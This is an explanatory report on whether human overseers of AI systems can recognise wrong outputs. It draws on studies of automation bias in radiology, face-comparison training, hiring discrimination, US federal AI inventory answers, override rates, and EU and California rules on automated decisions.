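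Every reading in the experiment came with a suggestion, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* adds this comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. The table shows the results of both experiments by level of experience. The last two columns cover the scans with these false marks and give the share of readings in which people rated them unremarkable.

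| Experience | Mammograms: correct when the suggestion was right | Mammograms: correct when the suggestion was wrong | Harmless brain scans: without AI | Harmless brain scans: with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

When the AI was wrong, very experienced readers did best in both experiments, but in the mammography experiment they still got more than half of those cases wrong. In the brain scan experiment, false findings did not change their rate, although each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

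Neither result gives a reliable estimate for a working hospital. Sánchez notes that the suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' study did not come from a real system, that their error rate, 12 in 40, was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the readings. With a lower error rate, radiologists would see fewer wrong suggestions, but they might also trust the system more and check it less.

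Experienced readers can also miss cancers because the AI did not mark them. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but its comparison was the right one because the same readers had found many of these cancers without AI.

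Seniority seems to help trainee radiologists too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with 20 residents, in which the more advanced residents had about a tenth the odds of being misled. With so few people, the true effect could be considerably smaller. The residents also read written descriptions of breast images, not the images themselves.

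Expertise had a smaller effect in education. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with paid online participants who judged tutoring decisions. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and online participants 75.5% (p = 0.034). When the AI gave only its written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. Fluent reasoning may persuade experts as easily as non-experts, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

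In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the ratings wrong by two points and 55% of those wrong by four. The study did not include non-experts, so it doesn't show how much expertise contributed.

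Experts may also misunderstand the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which subject experts oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most of them started grading every test by hand and comparing their marks with the system's. This can work for thirty tests but not for thousands. Some participants suggested the better approach of concentrating on cases where the system seemed most likely to make mistakes, such as unusual answers, or where it had failed a student by awarding too few points. To do this well, they would need to know the system's weaknesses, which people don't learn from grading tests.

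There is some evidence that expertise fades when people work with AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced software to detect polyps during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the software, the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points. Because the study only compared two periods, a different mix of patients might explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, a doctor who was a competent overseer when the hospital bought the system could become a weaker one by using it.

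### What the Swedish mammography trial measured

The strongest favourable evidence comes from a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. It assigned almost 106,000 women at random to AI-supported reading or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, and Sánchez gives the main figures:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
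|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% (95% CI 76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |

The improvement in detection was statistically significant (p = 0.031). The difference in cancers found between screenings was not significant, but the trial showed that AI-supported reading was no worse on this measure, within a margin set in advance. Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. For a hospital deciding whether to introduce such a system, these results are very good and much more relevant than those of an experiment with invented suggestions.

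The trial's results do not measure how well radiologists catch the AI's errors, because the trial compared two complete ways of working. Suppose women in a screening programme have 100 cancers, and radiologists with AI find 80 of them. The AI might mark 78 of the 100, and the radiologists might confirm all of these and find 2 of the remaining 22. Or the AI might mark only 60, and the radiologists might confirm all of these and find 20 of the remaining 40. The programme detects 80% of cancers either way, but the radiologists catch 9% of the AI's misses in the first case and 50% in the second. To distinguish the two cases, the researchers would have to report separately how many of the cancers missed by the AI the radiologists found, and compare this with what the same or similar radiologists found without AI.

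A programme can therefore benefit greatly from a good enough AI even if its radiologists are poor overseers. That may be acceptable until the AI gets worse, for example because the hospital buys a new scanner that produces slightly different images. The radiologists would then have to notice a change that the trial never tested.

AI does not improve every expert's work, either. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians evidently did not make full use of advice that was better than their own judgement. Sánchez plausibly suggests that AI helps more when its output is easy to check, though the trials did not test this. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, but checking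 a diagnosis requires much the same reasoning as making one.

### Experience and courses in comparing faces

Research on face comparison is useful here because the right answers are known and because many organisations already treat completing a course as proof of competence. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) studied Australian passport officers who check for identity fraud in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. Their software searches a database for faces similar to an applicant's and shows the officer the eight closest. The officer must pick out any earlier photograph of the same person or decide that there is none, in which case all eight are false matches.

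Each participant had 18 seconds per set, and half of the sets contained a true match. The 24 ordinary passport officers were right 48.1% of the time, about as often as the 48 untrained students and members of the public (47.6%). The officers' years of service made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Seven specialist examiners did much better, at 69.1%.

An earlier study, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), found that passport officers did no better than students. When officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them, they accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs. Some officers were very accurate, but neither their experience nor their training explained why.

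The examiners may have done better because they had received more training, but they also spent more of their day comparing faces, worked alongside other specialists, and may have chosen the job because they were good at it. Seven people are too few to separate these explanations.

Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, measured people's accuracy before and after four professional courses and compared the changes with those in control groups.

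| Course | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two one-hour online courses | 60 students, and 30 who took a health and safety course | No improvement on any of three tests |
| Half-day course | 204 staff of an Australian agency, and 42 online workers who took a course on resolving conflicts | No improvement on any of three tests |
| Three-day course | 32 police staff in the UK, and 20 students who took courses known not to work | Improvement on two tests, but not on realistic casework |

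The results of the half-day course were 5 to 14 times more likely if it had no effect than if it had one. Yet 93% of the trainees believed they had improved, so an employer who evaluated the course with a satisfaction survey would have considered it a success.

After the three-day course, trainees were right 93% of the time on a test with good studio photographs. On pairs that resembled their casework, such as a police photograph and a frame from a security camera, they were right 72% of the time, compared with 71% for the students. So the course helped least with the task the police needed it for. Towler and colleagues suggest that poor images may not contain enough detail for the method the course taught.

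In the evaluation, only the students in the online courses were randomly assigned to their groups, and the final tests came too soon after the courses to detect later benefits. None of the courses taught people to check an AI system. But comparing faces is the skill that reviewers need under the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification, so a certificate from a half-day course would be weak evidence that they have the "necessary competence".

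### Practice with feedback

Practice with feedback is probably the most promising form of training, but its benefits are easy to overstate. Towler and colleagues cite research in which people got better at comparing faces after working with someone more accurate. White and colleagues cite experiments in which people improved when told whether their answers were right. Both teams suggest that long mentoring and feedback at work could explain the specialist examiners' skill.

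All eleven courses that Towler and colleagues reviewed included practical exercises with feedback, but the short ones still did not work. A few hours of feedback may be too little, or the exercises may not have resembled the job closely enough. The existing results don't show how much practice people need, and none of these studies randomly assigned working examiners to be mentored or not.

*When experience does not promote expertise*, a later study, found that security professionals who check identity documents failed to detect fakes when these were rare. It recommends practice on forged documents and on genuine ones that belong to someone else, with varied photographs and feedback on each kind of error. Wrong outputs from a good AI system are also rare, so planting errors and giving immediate feedback, as airports do, would give reviewers more practice.

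Medical educators have proposed a similar approach. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends simulations in which clinicians receive deliberately wrong AI advice and learn to form their own opinion first. This seems sensible, particularly as the Pakistani trials have already shown how to create such cases. A good next trial would give feedback on a set of faulty recommendations to a randomly chosen half of the physicians, then test all of them on new ones some weeks later.

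Choosing the right people may achieve more than training them. In the 2015 passport study, officers' accuracy ranged from 20% to 85%, a far larger difference than any of the courses produced. White and colleagues therefore propose selecting staff with tests that resemble the work. Employers could select AI overseers this way, although few have enough candidates to turn many away.

There is less research on time pressure. Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial gave both groups 75 minutes, so it can't show whether more time would have helped. In White and colleagues' first experiment, students had no time limit and were right about 42% of the time, while a different group later scored 47.6% with 18 seconds per set. Because the people and images differed, this comparison can't rule out that the limit hurt accuracy, but the task was evidently hard even without one.

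### Discrimination in hiring and lending

Catching errors is harder when overseers have preferences of their own. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first collected data from 528 people who played applicants. Each applicant did sums and decided how much borrowed money to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system, a "fair" one that ignored gender and nationality and a "generic" one that used them and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

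Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, alone or with advice from one of the systems. Those with advice could see how the AI had graded every characteristic, and the researchers told those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems to the same extent. Without AI, they had tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared, but discrimination by nationality did not decrease. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians. Human oversight therefore failed to stop the AI's discrimination, and the overseers added some of their own when they overrode the fair system to suit their preferences.

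Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this reluctance to follow a machine's advice as algorithm aversion, so the professionals' decisions were not a simple case of automation bias. An overseer can evidently reject much of a system's advice and still let its discrimination influence her decisions.

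The experiment was unusual in being large and involving people who do this kind of work. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study recruitment, note that there are still few comparisons of the fairness of people, AI and the two together. But choosing between short profiles online is not the same as hiring a colleague. The professionals were also not trained in how to correct discrimination, so although the experiment shows that a warning was not enough, it does not show whether a good course would have been.

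### Authority and incentives

The Joint Research Centre's experiment also offers some of the best evidence on incentives. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done the sums or how much that applicant had repaid, and they earned nothing extra for treating applicants fairly. The generic systems predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 91% against 85% in hiring), so professionals who wanted to earn more had a reason to accept discriminatory advice.

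Money does not fully explain their behaviour, though. Most would have earned significantly more by following either system every time, but they often did not. Because everyone in the same job was paid the same way, the experiment also can't show whether rewarding fairness would have changed the result.

Afterwards, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer. They expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines and put its interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they rarely learned whether a decision was right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the study, recommends giving decision-makers such guidance, along with data on their own performance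 and possible biases.

Thirteen volunteers can't represent a profession, but their answers suggest a limit to training. A personnel manager may already know what a course on bias would tell her, that a system marks women down, and still accept its ranking because she believes her employer wants the candidates with the highest predicted performance.

Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that automation bias can decrease when users feel accountable for their own decisions, and he also recommended teaching them how the system reasons. His experiment tested neither measure. None of these experiments varied the overseer's authority either, for example by requiring a random half of the participants to get a manager's signature before rejecting an output. Such a trial would be fairly cheap, and it would show whether overseers who can recognise an error stop reporting it when rejecting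 an output becomes harder than accepting it.

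## How firms and public bodies comply

Organisations usually document an overseer's competence with role descriptions, training logs, quiz results, escalation routes and statistics on how often people override the system. Some of these records show that the overseer understands the system and others show that she has the authority to reject its outputs, but many show neither.

### From purchase to assigned overseer

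Suppose an employer with 800 staff buys a tool that ranks job applicants and keeps the provider's manual, accuracy figures and contract on file. These documents show that the employer had information about the tool, but not that anyone there understood it. Large buyers also have trouble understanding the tools they buy. ExecutiveGov reports that officials at US federal agencies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that they had limited access to data scientists who could evaluate vendors' proposals.

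The legal department then writes a note that classifies the tool as high-risk. This classification determines which duties apply, but the note does not describe the people who will carry them out. The personnel director chooses a recruiter as overseer and writes a role description that allows her to reorder or reject any ranking. An administrator then sets up her account in the software. If she can view rankings but not change them, the role description is wrong about her authority, so an inspector should check both the description and the account settings.

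The recruiter takes an online course and passes a quiz. Asking her what "algorithmic bias" means tests her general AI literacy. It would be better to show her five rankings and ask which one reflects the tool's known difficulty with foreign diplomas. Finally, the employer decides whom she should call if the tool behaves strangely and who may suspend it, and the software begins to log her decisions.

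| Document | Evidence of knowledge | Evidence of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's manual and accuracy figures | None | None |
| Note classifying the tool | None | None |
| Organisational chart | None | Weak, because it shows only rank |
| Role description | None | Moderate, because practice may differ |
| Course completion log | Weak, because it shows only attendance | None |
| Quiz on AI in general | Moderate for AI, weak for this tool | None |
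| Quiz on this tool's known errors | Good until the tool changes | None |
| Permissions of the overseer's account | None | Good for what she can technically do |
| Escalation route | None | Good if records show that people have used it |
| Log of overrides and what followed | Good if someone checked who was right | Good if the decisions changed |

The public record of a real hiring tool can be much less detailed. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used AI to screen résumés. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, a list drawn from the federal inventory of AI uses, shows the tool as high-impact, its vendor as "AIS" and its appeal process as in progress. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, ICE first deployed the tool in January 2026 and had retired it by July. Neither source identifies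 who reviewed the tool's results or what that person could change.

That information could have mattered for another ICE tool, or possibly an earlier version of the same one. In autumn 2025, ICE used AI to find recruits who were already law enforcement officers and so needed only four weeks of online training instead of eight weeks at its academy. The Independent, citing NBC News, reports that the tool selected applicants who had the word "officer" anywhere in their résumé. A recruiter who opened a loan officer's résumé would have noticed the mistake at once, without a course on AI, but her role would have had to include opening the résumés.

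### What European employers have on file

Abhishek Sharma, a consultant who assesses whether companies are ready for the AI Act, repeatedly found the same gaps in about a dozen organisations. In his opinion article *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, he writes that companies asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. He would accept a named reviewer, the reviewer's decision-making powers, the events that should make the reviewer intervene, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. He writes that "the room often goes quiet" when he asks for the escalation path or the threshold for suspending a system.

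Many of these organisations assumed that their vendor's documents would cover their own duties. Some could not list all their systems. People named three or four, and then the personnel department mentioned a screening tool it was testing. Sharma sells help with these problems, and his clients are not a random sample, so his experience does not show how common the gaps are. But his list of evidence is useful because nearly all of it concerns authority and procedure, so a company could produce everything on it and still have a reviewer who does not understand the system.

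Since February 2025, the European Commission has collected examples of companies' AI literacy programmes in an online repository. The companies describe their own programmes, which often consist of a basic course for everyone and further modules for particular jobs. The Commission warns that copying an example does not create a presumption of compliance with Article 4. It has also advised that employers need no certificate, can keep an internal record of their training, and do not have to measure what employees know, so an employer that follows this advice may only have a record of who completed the training.

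Many workers don't have even that much training. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Only 39% reported any training or education in AI, and about two-thirds of those who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. The survey covered general AI use and included many countries outside Europe, so it has no figures for the people European employers assign to oversee high-risk systems.

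### The competence clause in ISO/IEC 42001

Companies that want outside confirmation can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies and routines with which an organisation controls its AI. Clause 7.2 requires the organisation to do four things:

1. determine what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance
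2. ensure that they are competent on the basis of education, training or experience
3. where necessary, act to acquire the missing competence and evaluate whether the action was effective
4. keep documents as evidence of competence

ISO's standards for quality management and information security contain nearly the same clause, so none of this is specific to overseeing AI. An auditor typically asks for a list of roles with the competence each requires, often as a matrix, and for CVs, certificates and training records that match it. Auditors also interview some staff, which can reveal that an overseer doesn't know how to stop the system.

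The organisation decides what competence each role requires. If the employer in the example decides that its recruiter needs a two-hour course and she takes it, the auditor has little reason to object. The duty to evaluate effectiveness is more demanding, but employers often meet such duties with a feedback form. A form like this would have made even the ineffective half-day course in face comparison look like a success. An employer could instead compare how many planted errors its overseers catch before and after the course. This would count as evidence under the standard, though the standard does not require it.

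A management system certificate covers only the activities within its stated scope. A bank could certify its management system for fraud detection and leave out hiring, so a job applicant who sees the certificate on the bank's website would learn nothing about the competence of the person who reviews her application.

### Validation staff in banks

Banks have more practice in documenting their validators' authority. A typical validation report lists the model's weaknesses and gives each one an owner and a deadline. If the bank then changes the model, that is evidence of what regulators call effective challenge, while a weakness that appears in three successive reports suggests that the validators understood the model but lacked influence.

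Outsiders can learn little about the validators themselves. JPMorgan Chase's annual reports describe a model risk function that reviews and approves models and is independent of the people who own them. This is evidence of formal authority and independence, but banks do not usually publish how many validators they employ, what they studied or how many models each one reviews. The number of models per validator would be especially useful, because an expert with forty to validate in a year may have time for little more than the paperwork.

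### Operator training in the US federal inventory

US federal agencies must publish an answer about operator training for some of their AI uses. Some had already described their general approach in 2025 compliance plans. The Department of Labor had an impact assessment form, and the Department of Transportation had a committee to advise on risks to safety and rights, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*. Such arrangements show who examines a system before the agency uses it, but not whether the employee who later works with it can recognise a wrong output.

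The inventory covers that employee more directly, though only in one multiple-choice question. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* asks whether the agency has established the operator training that M-25-21 requires. M-25-21 also requires agencies to assess operators, but the question doesn't cover assessment, the content of the training, or how many operators have completed it.

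AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* tabulates agencies' answers in OMB's consolidated file for 2025. Of 3,611 reported uses, agencies classified 445 as high-impact. They reported that operator training was established for 45 of these (10%) and in progress for 82 (18%), and gave no answer for the other 318 (71%). The 445 exclude 110 uses that are presumed high-impact under OMB's rules but that agencies decided were not.

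OMB required an answer only for high-impact uses that were fully deployed, so agencies could leave the question blank for pilots, systems in development and retired systems. The 318 blanks therefore do not mean that those systems have untrained operators. Agencies also answered before the training requirement took effect in April 2026, and could properly report that training was still in progress.

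A complete count by stage would need every row of OMB's file, but published figures allow a rough one. AI Analytics lists the 115 high-impact uses with a named vendor and gives each one's stage and its answer on appeals, which OMB also required only for deployed uses. Nineteen have no answer, and most of these blanks were permissible because at least 13 of the uses were pilots or still in development. Only five or six of the 99 deployed uses on the list lack an answer.

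The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), by contrast, seems to have left required answers blank for most of its deployed high-impact uses. It reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses. Judging by FedScoop's figures, about 94 of these were deployed before the April deadline, so the department could leave the questions blank for the other 121. Agencies answered the question on appeals for 128 high-impact uses in total, and the vendor list shows that at least 94 of those answers came from other agencies. VA can therefore have answered for at most 34 uses, which leaves at least 60 deployed uses without a required answer. Agencies left the question on operator training blank for 318 uses and the one on appeals blank for 317, so the pattern is probably the same for training.

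Other evidence supports this reading. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said VA had disclosed less about risk management than in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information on reducing risk. So some of the 318 blanks are permissible and others are real omissions, and VA probably accounts for a large share of both.

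### Updates after the April 2026 deadline

VA posted a new version of its inventory in April and filled in all the required fields for its 90 remaining deployed high-impact uses. AI Analytics last rebuilt its table from OMB's consolidated file on 20 August 2026, and that file evidently did not include VA's new answers. The widely quoted figure of 318 blanks is therefore out of date for VA, the agency with the most high-impact uses.

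An agency can fill in an inventory field before it has finished the work the field describes. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact AI use had proper guardrails, but its updated inventory showed that monitoring protocols were still in progress and the independent review was incomplete.

The Department of Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, three months after the deadline. FedScoop found that the department had filled in most of the risk fields but removed some earlier answers. Customs and Border Protection stopped classifying a traveller identity verification system as high-impact and erased the answers for it without giving a reason. ICE reclassified a licence plate reader as a pilot, although it had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted its answers too. The deleted answers had all said "in progress". M-25-21 exempts limited pilots from the minimum practices,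 so both changes may be lawful, but the public can no longer see whether anyone trained the operators.

An inventory answer can be uninformative, as with Mobile Fortify, ICE's face recognition app. Agents use it to photograph people in the field and look for matches in government databases. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Mobile Fortify* entry in the January inventory, as reproduced on a third-party website, the app had been in operation since May 2025 and none of the risk practices was complete. The answer on operator training is "Development of monitoring protocols is in-progess" [sic], the same as the answer on monitoring. Someone may have chosen the wrong option, but either way the entry contains no information about what agents learn before they rely on a match.

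The Department of Justice, which reported 114 high-impact uses, had still not posted an update by August, according to FedScoop. In January, the department's Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had not completed any of the requirements for its nine deployed high-impact uses.

### Face recognition searches without training

In September 2023, GAO reported on seven law enforcement agencies in the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, including the FBI, that used commercial and non-profit face recognition services. All seven began using these services without requiring any training. Between October 2019 and March 2022, they ran roughly 63,000 searches, about 60,000 of them while they had no training requirement. By April 2023, two of the seven required training.

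GAO also found that FBI officials had told colleagues who dealt with privacy and civil liberties that certain staff had to take a course before using one of the services. In practice, the FBI only recommended the course. Of the 196 employees who had used the service, 10 had completed the course.

GAO checked completion records and found that ten of 196 users had taken the course. The records could not show whether those ten made fewer mistakes than the other 186. The 2026 inventory entries don't report completion, so they would not reveal a similar gap today. According to Air Force Times, GAO officials recently summed up their approach to AI oversight as "Show me, don't just tell me", and a multiple-choice answer falls well short of that standard.

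### General training for general tools

Training people is particularly hard when a tool has no fixed purpose. VA lets its clinicians use two chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patients' information. Staff most often use them to draft clinical notes and summarise care, according to a sample of prompts in the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

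VA offered presentations, tip sheets and written instructions. Within 90 days, more than 10,000 people were active on one of its online discussion sites about AI, which shows interest but does not establish competence. Staff also shared prompts through an internal application, where the inspectors found 135 prompts, 79 of them clinical. VA did not centrally evaluate the prompts or the text they produced, although a poorly worded prompt can lead to errors that affect a diagnosis.

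VA did not classify the chat tools as high-impact. Its leaders compared them to search engines and emphasised the responsibility of the individual user. The department did classify Ambient AI Scribe, which also drafts clinical notes, as high-impact, so it had to test that tool and provide human oversight. Correcting a draft note is much the same task with either tool, but VA has a duty to train doctors for it only when they use Ambient AI Scribe.

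VA also had no way to identify AI-written notes afterwards. If a note contains a wrong dose, investigators can't tell from the record whether a doctor mistyped it or missed an error in the AI's draft. VA therefore can't find out which mistakes its clinicians miss most often, and a good course would need to cover those mistakes. VA has agreed to evaluate whether the chat tools are high-impact and to include AI-related risks in its patient safety programmes.

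### What an override rate can mean

Organisations that trace a system's outputs often report how many of those outputs people overrode. This figure is easy to collect because the software records it automatically, but it combines how often the system is wrong, how many of its errors the overseer rejects, and how many correct outputs the overseer rejects.

Override rate = (share of wrong outputs × hit rate) + (share of correct outputs × false-alarm rate)

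Three overseers who each review 1,000 outputs and override 40 have the same override rate, but their reasons can be quite different.

| | Careful overseer, good system | Inattentive overseer, good system | Reluctant overseer, poor system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 0 | 38 | 0 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% | 4% |
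| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 48 | 160 |

The second overseer rejects outputs roughly at random, perhaps because she thinks her manager expects a few rejections. The third rejects only the most obvious errors. A higher rejection rate would be no easier to interpret, since it could come from a worse system, a more careful overseer or one who distrusts machines. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment, professionals often overrode a fair system to suit their own preferences.

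An organisation can distinguish these cases by rechecking a sample of the outputs the overseer accepted. If an independent expert examined 200 of the 960 accepted outputs, she could expect to find about 2 errors in the first case, 10 in the second and 33 in the third. She should also recheck the 40 overrides, which would show that the second overseer was nearly always wrong to reject. The expert should form her own view before seeing the overseer's decisions or the system's outputs.

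Comparing colleagues' override rates can also help, as long as the software assigns cases at random. If nine recruiters each override about 4% of rankings and a tenth overrides almost none, the system's quality can't explain the difference, because all ten see a similar mix of cases. The tenth may be inattentive, or her manager may discourage overrides. Changes over time are harder to interpret. If everyone's rate falls from 4% to 1% over six months, the provider may have improved the tool, or the recruiters may have stopped looking closely.

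Override logs are better evidence of authority. An employer can count how many of an overseer's rejections of the tool's output were reversed by managers, and measure how long the rest took to have an effect. If managers reversed 30 of a recruiter's 40 rejections, an expert should check who was right. If the recruiter was usually right, she has the knowledge to oversee the tool but not the authority. If the log contains no rejections, the employer can't tell whether she could have made one without testing this with a planted error.

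If managers set a target to prove that their overseers are active, such as overriding at least 3% of outputs, an overseer could meet it by rejecting every thirtieth output without reading any.

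## What happens when the overseer cannot evaluate the system

An overseer who can't tell a wrong output from a correct one contributes little more than formal approval. Employers tend to respond with more training, even though it is the natural remedy for only one of the five problems that can cause this inability.

### Five causes of inability

The table uses the benefits caseworker who confirms fraud flags as its example.

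| Cause | What it looks like | Can training cure it? | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer lacks expertise | A new caseworker doesn't know which income counts | Often, if the course is long and specific enough | Training, or a better-qualified person |
| The vendor withholds information | The factors behind the risk score are a trade secret | No | Contract terms, or another product |
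| The model's reasoning is opaque | The vendor discloses everything, but nobody can say why this claim scored 80 | Only in part | A simpler model |
| The volume leaves no time | 120 flags arrive each day | No | More staff, or fewer flags |
| The system outperforms the overseer | It finds patterns across thousands of claims that no caseworker could see | Rarely | Statistical checks on its results |

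A caseworker who sees only a score can't tell whether the vendor is keeping the model's workings secret or the model is too complex to explain. A contract can require the vendor to disclose which factors the model uses, but disclosure does not help much if the model combines thousands of weak signals in a way its own engineers can't summarise. Training can teach her that the model often misreads irregular income, but she would still need the payslips to check whether it misread a particular claim.

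Outperformance causes a different difficulty, because here a conscientious overseer can do harm. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of yes-or-no decisions, the caseworker would be wrong in 15% if she judged the same files alone, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the system will be right in 77% of those. If she always follows her own view, the error rate triples. Yet the disagreements contain 85% of the system's errors, so she is still useful if someone better placed can settle them. (In practice the share would be lower, since hard cases tend to be hard for both.)

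An agency can find out which problem it has by planting errors in case files and varying the conditions of review. If caseworkers catch far more errors with an hour per file, the agency needs more staff. If they catch more once they see the payslips and the factors behind the score, they lacked information. If senior investigators with complete files and plenty of time do no better than the caseworkers, the errors probably can't be detected by reviewing single cases.

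### When the decision counts as automated

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in February 2018, human review stops a decision from counting as solely automated only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change it. She should also consider all the relevant data. A caseworker who sees only a risk score fails this test, however senior she is, so her agency's decision is still solely automated. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, it is then unlawful unless a law authorises it, a contract with the person makes it necessary, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation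 that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision, so it still needs someone who can evaluate the output.

The SCHUFA case extended Article 22 to companies that only supply a score. A lender had refused credit to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency told OQ the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the weighting secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies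 even if nobody invokes it.

This test concerns how much the score influences the decision, which an authority can measure without examining anyone's training. If a bank refuses 98% of applicants below a certain score, that is strong evidence of influence, though the Court did not set a percentage. A high refusal rate doesn't show whether the officer understands the score. The ruling appears to cover both an officer who refuses these applicants because she doesn't understand the score and has nothing else to go on, and an expert who refuses them because they really are poor risks.

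California's 2025 privacy regulations make competence part of the definition of "human involvement". The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they exempt decisions with human involvement. The law firm Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote the rules, told critics who feared a loophole that the rules also apply to technology that uses AI.

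A personnel manager could meet the interpretation requirement by explaining what a ranking means, without knowing why the tool put one applicant above another. The requirement to consider other information is harder to meet because she has to read the applications, but an inspector would struggle to establish that she had analysed them.

The consequences are milder in California than in Europe. A business without sufficient human involvement may still use the technology for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, but it must notify people, explain the decision on request, and generally let them opt out. It can often replace the opt-out with an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Foley's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*.

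### When use has to stop

Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system when they have reason to consider that it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even if people use it as instructed. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority without undue delay.

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to stop using a system when it suspects a risk, but not merely because its overseers can't evaluate the system. If a hospital's radiologists admit that they can't judge whether new software marks the right spots, the hospital may well be in breach of its duty to assign competent overseers, but Article 26(5) doesn't require it to switch the software off unless it also suspects a risk. A hospital whose radiologists can't recognise errors is the least likely to suspect one, so the suspicion would have to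 come from elsewhere, such as complaints, a recheck of old scans or a warning from the provider. US federal agencies have a broader duty, because they must discontinue a high-impact use that lacks the required operator training, whether or not they suspect a particular risk.

Under the same paragraph, a financial institution that follows the EU's rules on internal governance automatically meets the duty to monitor its system. The exemption mentions only monitoring, so the duty to suspend presumably still applies.

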